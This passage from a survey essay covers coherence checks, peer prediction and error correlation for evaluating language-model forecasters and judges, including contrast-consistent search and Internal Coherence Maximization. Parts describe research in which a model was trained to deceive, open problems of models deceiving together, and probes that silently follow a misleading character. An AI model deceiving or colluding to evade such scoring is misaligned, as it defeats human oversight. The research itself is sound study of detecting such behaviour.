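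The corrected forecasts can still contradict each other. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster corrects the original question using the first paraphrase and gets about 0.55, but it corrects the first paraphrase using the second and gets about 0.65. Applying the method repeatedly narrows such gaps, but it is expensive. One round with all ten rules takes 49 calls to a language model per question. Paleka and colleagues estimated that four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, so they tested only a few combinations.

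The table shows their results on the news questions after four rounds. Violations are average arbitrage profits, and lower is better in every column.

| Rule used for correction | Violations of that rule, before and after | Violations of all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
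| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced violations of the rule it targeted. But correcting for negation made the model less accurate and roughly doubled its violations of the conditional rule, from 0.062 to 0.131. Correcting for expected evidence did best, reducing average violations across all ten rules and slightly improving the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues had expected this rule to help because it makes the model consider how other events bear on the question, but they concluded that their results gave no clear evidence that it did. They also concluded that correcting for one rule did not reliably improve accuracy or reduce violations of other rules.

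A worse Brier score is consistent with the dominance theorem, because the theorem covers the question and its negation together, while the Brier score here counts only the original question. If a model answers negated questions badly, mixing those answers into the original forecast can make it worse. This probably explains the result, since language models have often had trouble with the word "not".

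### Methods compared on 2026 questions

Yuan and colleagues tested several corrections on a stronger forecaster, GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. The questions came from ForecastBench, a collection of yes-or-no questions drawn from prediction markets and regularly updated data such as economic statistics. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote three kinds of related questions: the complement, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. Each group had about seven questions, including the original.

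GPT-5.1 answered each question separately, and its forecasts contradicted each other. The probabilities of an event and its complement typically missed a total of 1 by about 0.22, and those of three or more alternatives by about 0.47 (root mean squares). The uncorrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.152 on the test set's 1,587 original questions, which were released between May and July 2026. The table shows how much each method changed that score and the contradictions. "Wrong totals" covers probabilities that should add up to 1, and "wrong order" covers the chains.

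| Method | Brier score | Wrong totals | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

Projection and prompting GPT-5.1 produced equally coherent forecasts, but projection improved accuracy and prompting reduced it. The prompt listed every rule the forecasts had to obey and asked GPT-5.1 to choose the coherent numbers that best matched its own judgement. It included the questions and the earlier forecasts, but not the reasoning behind those forecasts. The theorem guarantees a gain only for particular coherent forecasts, such as the nearest ones, so it does not rule out the loss from prompting.

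It doesn't strictly guarantee projection's 2.8% gain either, since the Brier score leaves out the related questions. In the published averages, GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.176 on the complements, worse than on the original questions. Projecting each original question with only its complement would have left the score on the original questions at about 0.152, because mixing in the less accurate forecasts would have cancelled the benefit of averaging. The improvement must therefore have come mainly from the alternatives and the chains.

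Averaging ten runs of the same question improved accuracy more than twice as much as projection, although it left about half of the contradictions in place. If the contradictions were due only to random variation between runs, averaging ten would cut the mean squared violation by 90%. It fell by 76% for complements, so most of those contradictions were probably noise. It fell by only 21% for sets of three or more alternatives, so GPT-5.1 must consistently give those alternatives probabilities that add up to the wrong total.

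### What the reasoning added

The most accurate method in the comparison used a second, smaller language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each group of questions, this model read GPT-5.1's forecasts and its evidence and arguments for each one. It then predicted yes or no for every question, and the probability it assigned to "yes" became the new forecast. Yuan and colleagues trained it to minimize the Brier score, the contradictions, and the distance from the original forecasts, with about equal weight on each.

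They argue for including the reasoning because two contradictory forecasts often rest on different information. In the election example, one forecast might come from thinking about how the party chose its candidate, and the other from the state of the economy and the polls. Projection uses only the numbers, so it produces a compromise between them. A reader of both arguments can judge which is better informed, or combine them.

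To find out which parts of the method mattered, Yuan and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | Brier score | Wrong totals | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
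| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |

The trained model improved accuracy more than three times as much with the reasoning as without it. Without the reasoning, it was about as accurate as projection, which requires no training. By contrast, dropping the penalty for contradictions made no significant difference to accuracy, and neither did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same question. Untrained GPT-5.1 improved its forecasts by rereading the reasoning but removed hardly any contradictions.

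As Yuan and colleagues stress, only the full method achieved large gains in both accuracy and coherence. But their experiment suggests that most of the improvement in accuracy came from reading the arguments, and little from coherence. The full method was far more coherent than a simple average of ten runs, but not significantly more accurate (p = 0.21).

The method needed an answer key for training. Yuan and colleagues trained the model on questions whose outcomes were known by the end of February 2026, then tested it on later ones. This is possible in forecasting because the outcomes of past questions become known and can be used to train a model to correct a forecaster's future forecasts. It would be harder for forecasts decades ahead, or for judgements that nobody will ever be able to check. Projection needs no outcomes, but it does require knowing how the questions are related. Claude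 Opus 4.7 worked out those relations here, and a language model screened the results. When Yuan and colleagues checked 150 of the approved groups by hand, they found no mistakes.

### Giving coherent people more weight

When there are several forecasters, contradictions can also show whose forecasts deserve more weight. Researchers have mainly studied this in people, and the early results were discouraging. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) recounts that studies from the 1980s and 1990s found no consistent correlation between people's coherence and their accuracy. Collins and colleagues think those studies were too small. They also note that the measurements were flawed, because the coherence scores let errors in opposite directions cancel out while the accuracy scores did not.

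*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* explains that the average of a crowd's forecasts is coherent if every judge is coherent and answers the same questions, but can be incoherent otherwise. Suppose one judge says only that the chance of rain is 0.3, and another says only that the chance of rain and wind together is 0.5. Each judge is coherent, but their combined forecasts are not, because rain and wind together can't be more likely than rain alone. The paper proposes projection for the whole crowd, which finds the coherent forecasts nearest to all the judges' forecasts taken together.

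Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) added weights to this method in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*. They used nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. The weights were based on two signs of credibility, how coherent a person's estimates were and how close they were to the consensus. The weighted versions were significantly more accurate than the unweighted method. However, only the first sign measures coherence, and closeness to the consensus may be a good sign for other reasons.

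Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, reported improvements of up to 30% over a simple average. This figure combines two steps that *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018) distinguishes: first making each person's judgements coherent, then giving the more coherent people more weight. In their experiments, 58 psychology students rated how likely various statements were to be true. Each of the 60 topics had four related statements, for example:

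- Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon.
- Neil Armstrong was not the first man to set foot on the moon.
- Buzz Aldrin was the first man to set foot on the moon.
- Either Armstrong or Aldrin was the first man to set foot on the moon.

Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data to isolate the effect of the weights. They first projected everyone's ratings onto the rule that the probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin must add up to the probability for either. Then they compared weighted with unweighted averages of the corrected ratings. One of their formulas, which they took from Wang and colleagues, gives each person the weight

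ω = exp(−β × ι)

where ι is the distance that projection moved the person's ratings and β sets how harshly the formula punishes incoherence. If a student gives Armstrong 0.7, Aldrin 0.4 and either of them 0.8, the nearest coherent ratings are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, so ι is about 0.17. The student's weight is then 0.84 if β is 1, about 0.18 if β is 10, and practically zero if β is 100, compared with 1 for a perfectly coherent student. A student who always says 0.5 gets even less weight.

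Weighting students by their rank in coherence reduced the error by 21.4% at best, compared with the unweighted average. Two features of the analysis may overstate this improvement. Collins and colleagues measured absolute error, which rewards exaggeration, and they found that harsh weights tend to favour people who are certain as well as coherent. They also drew groups of up to 100 from at most 30 students, so the large groups contained many duplicates.

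Weighting worked better when the students rated related statements far apart instead of one after another. Collins and colleagues attribute this to memory. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give coherent answers however long the gap, while a student who is guessing can keep the numbers consistent when the statements appear together, but not after dozens of other questions. Spacing the questions therefore makes coherence a better sign of knowledge. Weighting also helped in a different task, in which 2,858 people had to work out probabilities from given statistics, because the right answers followed from those statistics by Bayes' rule and the task mostly required coherent reasoning.

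A person's coherence on one topic was a poor guide to their accuracy on others. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, accuracy improved slightly if the statements were far apart and hardly at all if they were together. Coherence seems to have identified students who knew a particular fact rather than students who were generally reliable. It also sometimes favored students who were wrong, because a student who is certain that Aldrin was first can be perfectly coherent. Harsh weights can then let that student outvote everyone who had doubts.

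## Comparing several judges without an answer key

Comparing judges can expose errors that leave each judge coherent, such as a reversed ranking or a habit of preferring longer texts, as long as the judges don't all make the same error. For example, a student who is certain that Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon can answer related questions consistently, but will contradict anyone who names Neil Armstrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two judges who disagree about a question cannot both have a perfect score, while two who agree on everything may both be entirely right or entirely wrong.

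### Which scores the answers allow

Corrada-Emmanuel's method works for any test with a fixed list of possible answers. The examiner knows how often a judge gave each answer, but not how often each answer appears in the answer key or how many of the judge's answers are right. Simple arithmetic links these counts, and the method keeps every combination of the unknown counts that is consistent with the known ones.

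In his main example, a judge answers ten questions, each with a or b. An evaluation consists of three unknown numbers: Q, the number of questions whose correct answer is a; x, the number of those the judge got right; and y, the number of b questions the judge got right. Before the examiner sees any answers, 286 evaluations are possible. Suppose the judge then answers a four times and b six times.

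- The judge cannot have more correct answers of a kind than answers of that kind, so x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 6. This leaves 210 evaluations.
- Every question whose correct answer is a received either a correct a or a mistaken b, so Q = x + (6 − y). This leaves 35.

For example, Q = 7, x = 3 and y = 1 satisfies both inequalities but not the equation. Three correct a's and five mistaken b's would require eight questions whose answer is a. (One passage in the paper gives the first two totals as 285 and 235, but a direct count confirms 286 and 210.)

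The 35 remaining evaluations still include a perfect score and a score of zero, so the examiner can't prove anything about accuracy from one judge's totals. A second judge answers *a* seven times and *b* three times. Both judges took the same test, so the examiner can go through the possible answer keys and work out each judge's highest possible score.

| Correct answers in the key | First judge's best score on a questions | Second judge's best score on b questions |
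|---|---|---|
| 4 a, 6 b | 100% | 50% |
| 5 a, 5 b | 80% | 60% |
| 6 a, 4 b | 67% | 75% |
| 7 a, 3 b | 57% | 100% |

All other keys are worse for at least one judge. There is no key under which both judges get more than two-thirds of each kind of question right. If the examiner requires more than that, at least one judge has failed, whatever the correct answers are. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this a no-knowledge alarm.

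### An alarm for 25 comparisons

He applied the method to 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a test collection in which a judge can prefer answer A, prefer answer B, or declare a tie. One judge was GPT-4, and the other was the combined vote of MT-Bench's creators.

| Judge | A | B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench's creators | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Smaller of the two counts | 4 | 10 | 3 |

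Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off whenever the examiner requires an accuracy above about 46% on every verdict. His own rules don't support this figure. Suppose each judge must be right on at least a share t of the pairs whose correct verdict is A, and likewise for B and for ties. GPT-4 chose A only four times, so the key can contain at most 4/t A's. Similarly, it can contain at most 10/t B's and 3/t ties. These limits must add up to at least 25, so t can be at most 17/25, or 68%. Because the counts are whole numbers, the true limit is two-thirds.

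If the answer key had 6 A's, 15 B's and 4 ties, the creators could be right on 5 of the A's, 10 of the B's and all 4 ties, and GPT-4 on 4, 15 and 3. Each judge would then be right on at least about 67% of the items with each label, so the alarm is justified only if the examiner requires more than that.

This makes the alarm rather insensitive. Corrada-Emmanuel's earlier paper on the same pairs, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), compares both judges with the majority verdicts of other human experts. By that standard, the creators were right on only 25% of the pairs for which the experts preferred A, and GPT-4 was right on only 14% of the ties. Both judges would have failed a requirement of 50% accuracy on every verdict, but this can't be proved from their totals.

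Comparing the judges' answers question by question can reveal more than comparing their totals. Suppose two judges each answer "a" on five of ten questions but disagree on every question. The simple alarm doesn't go off because their totals are identical. But exactly one judge is right on each question, so they can't both be right more than half the time. This refinement doesn't help on the 25 MT-Bench pairs, where the question-by-question counts are still consistent with both judges being right two-thirds of the time.

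### What the alarm cannot detect

An alarm doesn't identify the judge at fault. In the ten-question example, the first judge falls short if the key contains seven a's, and the second falls short if it contains five. The fault may also lie in the test, if its questions have no correct answers. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that researchers who build an answer key from the votes of disagreeing experts should report the highest accuracy those experts could all have, given their disagreements. That would be more informative than the usual agreement rate, which was about 80% for MT-Bench's human experts.

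The more serious limit is that the alarm does not go off when judges make the same mistakes. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) acknowledge this in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* and recommend using enough judges that a few are more likely to fail than all at once. The number needed depends on how often judges share errors, and adding more won't help much if they usually do.

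### Paying for honest comparisons

So far the judges have reported what they think, but paid judges can save effort by answering at random. An examiner with no answer key could pay them for agreeing with each other, but then they could all earn the full amount by giving the same answer every time. Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes meant to avoid this. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed one for comparisons in *Carrot and Stick*.

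Suppose Anna compares A with B. The scheme picks a third item, C, and finds two other people: Ben, who compared C with B, and Carla, who compared C with A. Each answer s counts as 1 if the first item named won and −1 if it lost. Anna receives

s(Anna) × s(Ben) − s(Anna) × s(Carla)

so she gains by matching Ben and loses by matching Carla. If Anna thinks A is better than B, she has some evidence that A is good and that B is poor. She should therefore expect C to beat B more often than it beats A, which makes Ben more likely than Carla to give the same answer as her.

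The rule amounts to checking three people's answers for a circle. Anna earns 2 if the answers put C between A and B, nothing if they put C above or below both, and −2 if they form a circle. If everyone perceives the true order and the three items are in random order, she earns 2/3 on average by answering honestly and loses 2/3 on average by lying. If each person is right only 80% of the time, she still earns 0.24 on average by answering honestly.

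The scheme assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C even more often. This is slightly stricter than the rule that Chawla and colleagues tested on language models. The scheme also assumes that nobody can tell in advance which items are better and that people differ only by chance. Chen and colleagues give an example in which people differ by more than chance, because some phone buyers want the newest technology while others want something cheap and reliable. A buyer who wants the newest technology, but whose payment depends on the answers of two buyers who don't, may earn more by misreporting.

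Under these assumptions, honesty is a strict equilibrium, so anyone who departs from it while everyone else is honest expects to earn less. It also pays at least as much as any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy for turning impressions into answers. Ignoring the items and answering at random earns nothing on average. Only one strategy ties with honesty: if everyone reverses every answer, the payments stay the same. As with circular triads, the answers alone don't show which end of the ranking is the top.

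The theorem doesn't cover people who coordinate on an irrelevant order. If everyone ranks the items alphabetically, no circles can form and each person earns 2/3 on average, which is more than honest people earn when they are right 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues concede that such equilibria may pay better but think they are unlikely because they require complex coordination. That seems reasonable for strangers, but less so for copies of one language model, which may share an irrelevant preference without coordinating. The scheme also rewards people for reporting their impressions, whether or not those impressions are correct. If most judges mistake length for clarity, a judge who doesn't can expect to earn less than they do.

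Chen and colleagues tested the rule on the recorded preferences of 249 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% would have received a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. To fit the assumptions, the researchers included only women of similar age and background who had spent more than five minutes on their rankings.

A version for social networks rewards people for agreeing with a friend and penalises them for agreeing with a stranger. Among 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, honest reports of whether they listened to Lady Gaga would have earned 0.37 on average, and random reports almost nothing. Nobody received any money in either test, so the results show that the payments would have rewarded honesty but don't show whether they would have made people honest.

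### Predicting other judges' answers

Another kind of peer prediction tries to identify the better expert. In a talk, Qiu and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. It turns four times, because going around the large circle adds a turn, but most people say three. Someone who knows the answer can guess that others will say three, while people who say three seldom expect anyone to say four. An examiner who can't solve the puzzle could therefore trust Alice over Bob if she predicts his answer correctly and he fails to predict hers.

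A judge can easily exploit this simple rule by predicting the others honestly but choosing its own answer at random, so that nobody can predict it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) therefore asks the judges only for answers and uses a separate model to make the predictions. That model estimates the probability of Bob's answer before and after seeing Alice's, and Alice's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If her answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, she scores log 2, or about 0.69.

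Qiu and colleagues proved that if all the models start with the same beliefs about which answers are likely, all of them being honest is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected score. They also proved an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided that the group is large and its members come from the same population. Both results cover only the case where one model deceives while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues leave the case where models deceive together as an open problem.

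In experiments with about 37,000 questions, larger Llama models received higher scores than smaller ones, even though the predicting model was about the size of the smallest. The scores also helped distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones, even when the predicting model was more than 100 times smaller than the models it was scoring. When small models judged the answers directly, they did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. The retraining restored most of the accuracy it had lost, using a predicting model with only 135 million parameters.

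Shared misconceptions can still distort the scores. If most models say that the circle turns three times, a weak predicting model may predict the next answer better after seeing another "three" than after seeing the correct "four". The correct answer would then get the lower score. In the training experiment, only one of the four models had instructions to deceive, so the scores came mostly from comparisons with honest answers.

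### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Many systems use agreement more directly. They ask one model the same question many times, or ask several models, and treat a large majority as a sign that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) audits this practice. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course put 394 hard questions to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They drew 50 answers each time and collected 265,000 in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

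Agreement was a positive but weak sign of correctness. Its rank correlation with whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, the test and the prompt. The largest model agreed with itself most often, but its agreement was the weakest sign of correctness. In 77% of GPQA cases, at least 80% of its answers matched, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. When at least 80% of the mid-sized model's answers matched using step-by-step reasoning, the majority answer was wrong in 28% of cases.

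Some of this agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of the mid-sized model's majority answer stayed the same in every order on only 35% of them. Some questions were also ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key, so not every confident error was due to the model.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed these data to see why wrong answers agree. They simulated independent votes, using the wrong answers that each question attracted in other people's runs. These votes reproduced 81–93% of the agreement among GPT-4.1's wrong majorities on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. In separate tests of five open-weight models, the simulated votes reproduced practically all of the agreement. One tempting wrong answer per question is therefore enough to explain much of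 the wrong consensus, and more samples would only make the majority for that answer more certain.

Ding also checked whether different companies' models make the same confident errors. Three Claude models each answered 46 of the GPQA questions ten times, and Ding compared their majority answers with GPT-4.1's. The last column shows how often the models would choose the same wrong answer by chance, given how often each model picks each option.

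| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The result for Opus could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and all three results are based on very few questions. But larger studies have found results in the same direction.

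### How much different models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers about 350 models. Kohli (2026) reports in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that on some tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options per question, random errors would match a third of the time. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models.

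Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that n judges are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with ρ = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that above 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is much better than any one of them alone, but nine independent judges who agreed would be almost certain to be right. The answers counted as correct were the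 majority votes of 100 people, who were often divided, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of the sentences.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses. The table shows their results on 400 pairs with known preferences.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
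|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven models together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models from different companies were the most accurate judges but also shared the most errors. When one of them was wrong, another was wrong roughly 60% of the time. Adding weaker models provided more independent evidence, but the majority vote of all eleven was slightly less accurate than that of the best three.

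Mistakes in the reference verdicts could explain part of the high correlation, because good judges all appear wrong where the reference is wrong. If 3% of the verdicts were wrong and the judges otherwise made independent errors on 5% of pairs, their measured errors would correlate at 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the verdicts made little difference, but they tested this on the small models, which make many more errors of their own.

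Ignoring the overlap can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs, with ten votes on each from the small models. Treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

Forecasting errors seem to overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Some of this correlation may be unavoidable. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who say 50% every time have perfectly correlated errors because they face the same outcomes.

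Choosing models from different families helps only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations to tell whether it treats a claim as true. The error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

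The reason is that shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If two judges have error rates of 10% and 5%, the probability that both are wrong on the same item is 0.5% when their errors are independent and about 2.5% when the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.3. Replacing one judge with another whose errors are more independent but more frequent can therefore leave this probability unchanged.

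### Shared errors that show without an answer key

All of these correlations require known answers. Gorbett and colleagues combine checks within each model and between models to prove, without known answers, that models share some errors. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is.

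Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the examiner can be certain of six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the examiner can't prove that they share an error without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no better lower limit on the number of shared errors is possible without further assumptions.

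In tests on the models' written answers, this method found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors after correction for a tendency to say yes. It works worst on models that have learned to answer opposite claims consistently, because they rarely accept both claims. The method finds almost none of these models' shared errors, however many there are.

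## Using coherence to find or train truthful answers

Researchers also search for a set of answers that obeys the coherence rules, or train a model until its answers do, instead of testing answers the model has already given. This could produce accurate models without an answer key if giving true answers were the easiest way to obey the rules, but answers can also obey them without being true.

### Contrast-consistent search

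A language model can give a false answer even if it has the information to give a true one, for instance because it has learned to imitate human mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore examined models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a text, rather than their written answers. They reasoned that a model's representation of truth must give opposite values to a statement and its negation, and that few of its other representations would.

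Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both.
2. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
3. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the text is true. The model itself stays unchanged.

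If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two texts, training minimises the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything. To discourage this, the second term is small only if at least one probability is close to zero. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01.

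CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten collections of questions. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS on the same model got no worse.

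Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on every question leaves the total unchanged, so the formula doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used an answer key to pick the more accurate reading and reported that one. They suggest that statements of the form "A and B" could in principle show which end means "true", much as questions about combined events can expose reversed forecasts.

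Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, extended CCS to rankings, such as countries by size or product reviews by how favourable they are. One version asks about every pair of items and applies the same formula, but its answers can form circles. In the other versions the probe gives each item a score s. For items A and B, one of these versions minimises

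min( max(0, s(A) − s(B) + m), max(0, s(B) − s(A) + m) )

which is zero whenever the scores differ by at least the margin m, in either direction. The version that did best compares three items at a time and pushes the third clearly closer to one of the other two.

Because each item has a single score, the answers cannot form circles, so the absence of circles is no evidence that the ranking is right. The scores also don't show which end of the ranking is the top, so Stoehr and colleagues gave a ranking and its reverse the same mark. This is generous for short lists, since a random ranking of five items gets 66% of the pairs right on average if one may reverse it after seeing the answers. By this measure, the probes beat direct questions for two models with 100 to 124 million parameters and at least matched them for a model with seven billion.

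### Other features that obey the rule

The main objection to CCS is that almost anything satisfies its formula, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the formula are then exactly zero, the best possible result.

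They also showed that one can take any probe and replace each probability p with 1 − p on any set of questions, which reverses those answers without changing the formula's total. This holds for a version of the formula that Farquhar and colleagues corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike. The total stays the same because the formula never connects the answers to different questions. With 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets of yes-or-no answers, all equally good by this standard. The ranking formula has the same weakness, because any order of the items could satisfy it.

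The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, and a probe is too simple a formula to express every property. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then did no better than chance at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and many of its probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word.

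In a more realistic test, each prompt attributed an opinion, again chosen at random, to a character called Alice. The probes learned her opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the answer at the end of the text.

A third test is more worrying for an examiner. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt said that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, reproduced Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics, so checks on those topics would not have exposed them.

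The logical rule may have contributed little to CCS's results. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, does not use the rule, yet it gave similar answers to CCS when applied to the same pairs of texts. Farquhar and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the original experiments in which it was 97–98% as effective as CCS.

Defenders of CCS have replied that few features of a model resemble truth closely enough to pass its consistency test, so one could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few. A model can better predict internet text if it represents what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs can be coherent. The alternative systems objection therefore also applies to sets of beliefs represented within a single model.

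### Internal Coherence Maximization

CCS is now mainly of historical interest, because a later method did far better. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which works with labels instead of activations. It takes a set of claims, searches for the most coherent way to label them true or false, and trains the model on the result. The search tries to maximise

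U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each claim's label from the other labeled claims. For each claim, the program prompts the model with all the other claims and their labels, records the log probability the model assigns to this claim's label, and then adds up these values across all claims. The number α sets how much mutual predictability counts and starts at 50.

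Under ICM's simple consistency rules, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true, and neither can two different answers to a question that has only one. ICM doesn't check transitivity.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the two parts of the score with four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. The consistency rule requires a claim and its reverse to have opposite labels, which leaves four ways to label the set. Of these, labelling the claims for honesty and correct code both true scores best on predictability, because a model that sees one of them labelled true predicts the same label for the other.

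Even for a thousand claims, nobody could try every set of labels, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give eight claims random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, usually one that a rule connects to a claim that already has a label. Occasionally, pick a labelled claim again, so that early mistakes can be corrected.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
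4. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it anyway with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

The search occasionally accepts a worse score, an idea borrowed from simulated annealing. This helps it escape from sets of labels that no single change would improve.

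The table compares the results with other methods on Llama 3 models. The last three columns give accuracy after training on the labels named.

| Task | Asked directly | CCS | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Human or correct labels |
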